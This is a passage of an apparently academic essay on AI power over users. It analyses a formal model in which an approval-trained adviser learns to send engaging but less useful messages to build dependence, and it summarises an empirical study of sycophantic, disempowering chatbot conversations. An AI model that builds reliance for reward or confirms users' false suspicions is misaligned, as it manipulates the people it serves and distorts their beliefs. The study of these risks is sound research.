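Here *η* is how much a message builds reliance, and *δ* is the rate at which reliance fades. Flattering or engaging messages have a high *η*. The factor 1 − *ε* means that reliance grows more slowly as less independent behaviour remains. If every message has an *η* of 0.01 and reliance doesn't fade, a person who starts by ignoring the adviser will follow half of its advice after 69 rounds. If *η* is 0.1 and *δ* is 0.05, her reliance will level off at two thirds.

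Oberman defines the adviser's power as the furthest it could move the person from what she would do without it. He notes that this resembles Dahl's definition of power as getting people to do what they would not otherwise do. In a single round, the adviser's power can't exceed *ε*, because the person follows the adviser with probability *ε* and otherwise does what she would have done anyway. A small influence can still matter greatly if some mistakes are permanent. Suppose a person has only a 5% chance of following an adviser in each round, but following it even once would lead her into a situation she can't leave. The chance that she has avoided this after 14 rounds is 0.95¹⁴, or slightly less than half.

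Oberman defines the person's power differently, as what she can guarantee herself whatever the adviser says. Suppose a kind adviser always recommends exactly what she would have done. She loses nothing in practice, but if she follows 40 per cent of its advice and the adviser changes, she can be sure of getting her own way only 60 per cent of the time. Hume's account of power gave conflicting answers about the kind master who will certainly never hurt his servants. Oberman's definition gives a clear answer because it depends on what the adviser could do, not on what it is likely to do.

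His main example shows when an adviser benefits from building reliance. In every round, a person chooses between a hard task that she values and an easy alternative. On her own, she would always choose the hard task. The adviser's two main messages both recommend the alternative. One is as helpful as possible and builds no reliance. The other is more engaging but slightly less useful, so it gets 0.1 less approval in that round. The engaging message also raises reliance by 0.01, and because people approve more of an adviser's answers when they rely on it more, approval rises by 0.01 in every later round of the session. The adviser's reward is its total approval, with each round counting for 5 per cent less than the one before.

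In a session of 15 rounds, an engaging message in the first round leaves 14 rounds to make up for the 0.1 lost by sending it. The gain over those rounds is 0.01 × (0.95 + 0.95² + … + 0.95¹⁴), or about 0.097, which is too small. A 16th round adds one more term and raises the gain to about 0.102. The best policy is therefore to send no engaging messages in the shorter session and one, in the first round, in the longer session. If the relationship never ends, the best policy is to send the engaging message for the first 64 rounds, by which time the person is following about 47 per cent of the advice. If each round counts for only 1 per cent less than the last, the best policy is to continue until the person follows about 90 per cent.

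The sudden change at 16 rounds depends on the chosen numbers, but the general conclusion depends only on an immediate loss and a lasting gain. The assumption that greater reliance leads to greater approval is more questionable. The person in the model also never uses advice to make a different plan of her own, as a driver might when she infers from a recommended turn that there is traffic ahead. Her reliance does not fall when the advice serves her badly, although in the example it keeps leading her to an alternative she considers worthless. Many people would notice this and stop listening. Oberman admits that his rule for reliance is a caricature. The model shows how rewarding approval could give an adviser a reason to build dependence, but not that any existing system has learned to do so.

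### Whether such an adviser is still non-agentic

Whether an advisory system is an agent depends more on whether the later effects of its answers help explain why it gives them than on whether it can do more than talk. A minister who only advises a king is still an agent, while a thermostat isn't one even though it can switch on a heater.

Suppose a forecasting program is trained on old records, with each forecast scored separately. Its published forecasts may start a bank run, but it does not make them because they would have that effect. Oberman's adviser is different because its early messages are rewarded through the reliance they produce. If the company cut its sessions from 16 rounds to 15 and retrained the adviser, the engaging message would no longer be worth sending. The adviser and its training together therefore pass the test of Kenton and colleagues, because they would behave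 differently if their behaviour had different effects.

The adviser might still fail Carlsmith's test, which requires a system to make plans using a model of the world. In the 16-round session, it needs only to follow a fixed rule, sending the engaging message first and the helpful one after that. A program could do this without representing the user, her reliance or the end of the session. Training would have found the rule by trying different policies, so the finished program would not need to look ahead. A more capable adviser that worked out for itself how to make each user depend on it would pass.

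Neither the reward nor the session length can establish whether training for approval also gives a program preferences, and so lets it pass Abizadeh's welcome test. But calling the adviser non-agentic is misleading when its training rewards it for how its advice affects people over time. The label fits a forecasting program better, provided nobody selects its successors for the effects of their forecasts.

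### Influence in ordinary conversations

Real systems can influence people because somebody tells them to. If a charity instructs a chatbot to persuade people to donate, and those people donate, the charity gets what it wanted through the chatbot and so exercises power over the donors, whether or not the chatbot has any aims. Influence that nobody intended is harder to find because there is no instruction to look for.

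In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for such influence in about 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, which makes Claude. The team considered a conversation disempowering if it led someone to believe falsehoods, to make value judgements that were not really her own, or to act against her values. Because a chat rarely reveals a person's values, they mainly measured the potential for these effects. For instance, they counted potential disempowerment when a user let Claude write all her messages to her partner, even if she would have written much the same herself.

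One language model discarded conversations that were irrelevant to the question or in which the user had malicious aims. A second model rated the rest from "none" to "severe". In checks against human ratings, more than 95 per cent of its ratings were within one level of the human's.

| What the researchers measured | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076% |
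| Signs that a user had adopted distorted beliefs | 0.048% |
| Signs that a user had acted against her values | 0.018% |
| Signs of distorted value judgements | None found |

These rates are low, but at 100 million conversations a day, the first would amount to about 76,000 conversations a day. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1 per cent of those about software, which made up about 40 per cent of the total.

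The users often asked for this influence. In the most common pattern of distorted belief, a user wanted Claude to confirm a suspicion, Claude agreed, and the user built further suspicions on the answer. Some users became convinced of conspiracies, ended relationships or sent confrontational messages. Others sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had written, and regretted it at once because the words did not sound like their own. Sharma and colleagues do not report that anyone instructed Claude to produce these results. The users who regretted their messages had not got what they wanted, which makes it harder to say that they were exercising power through Claude.

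Sharma and colleagues saw each conversation in isolation, so they could not tell what most users did afterwards or would have done without Claude. They could recognise regret only if the user expressed it in the same conversation, so their figures for actual distortion probably miss many cases. But the models that rated the conversations also made mistakes, and users of other chatbots may behave differently. The researchers therefore do not present their figures as precise estimates. The figures also do not measure influence in the strict sense, because the study had no comparison group of people who did not use the chatbot.

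They also examined more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down. Moderate or severe potential became more common over the year, rising sharply around June 2025. A shift towards personal topics can't fully explain this, because the rate also rose within those topics. The rise roughly coincided with the release of new Claude models, but it was gradual, and the kinds of people who left ratings may have changed.

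The ratings are some evidence for Oberman's assumption that reliance and approval go together. Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort their beliefs, value judgements or actions. They did so even when they seemed to have adopted false beliefs, but not when they seemed to have acted against their values, probably because many of them already regretted it. The correlation doesn't show that dependence causes approval, because people who want agreement may both rely on a chatbot more and rate it more highly when it agrees with them.

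If developers trained a chatbot on ratings that reflect this approval, it could learn to encourage dependence. Developers often train a "preference model" to predict which answers people will prefer, then use its scores to train the chatbot. Sharma and colleagues tested whether a standard preference model favors disempowering answers. They had Claude write 3,600 conversations designed to elicit such answers and kept the 360 that seemed most likely to succeed. They then generated 32 answers to each and used the preference model to choose among them. Choosing from more answers neither reduced the share of disempowering ones nor increased it much. On these artificial prompts, then, the preference model's scores created little incentive for the chatbot to encourage dependence or to avoid it.

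Influence that began unintentionally can also become intentional. If a developer learned that users rated a chatbot more highly when they depended on it, and kept training on those ratings for that reason, the developer would be deliberately encouraging dependence. The developer would then be exercising power over the users, even if the conversations were the same as before.
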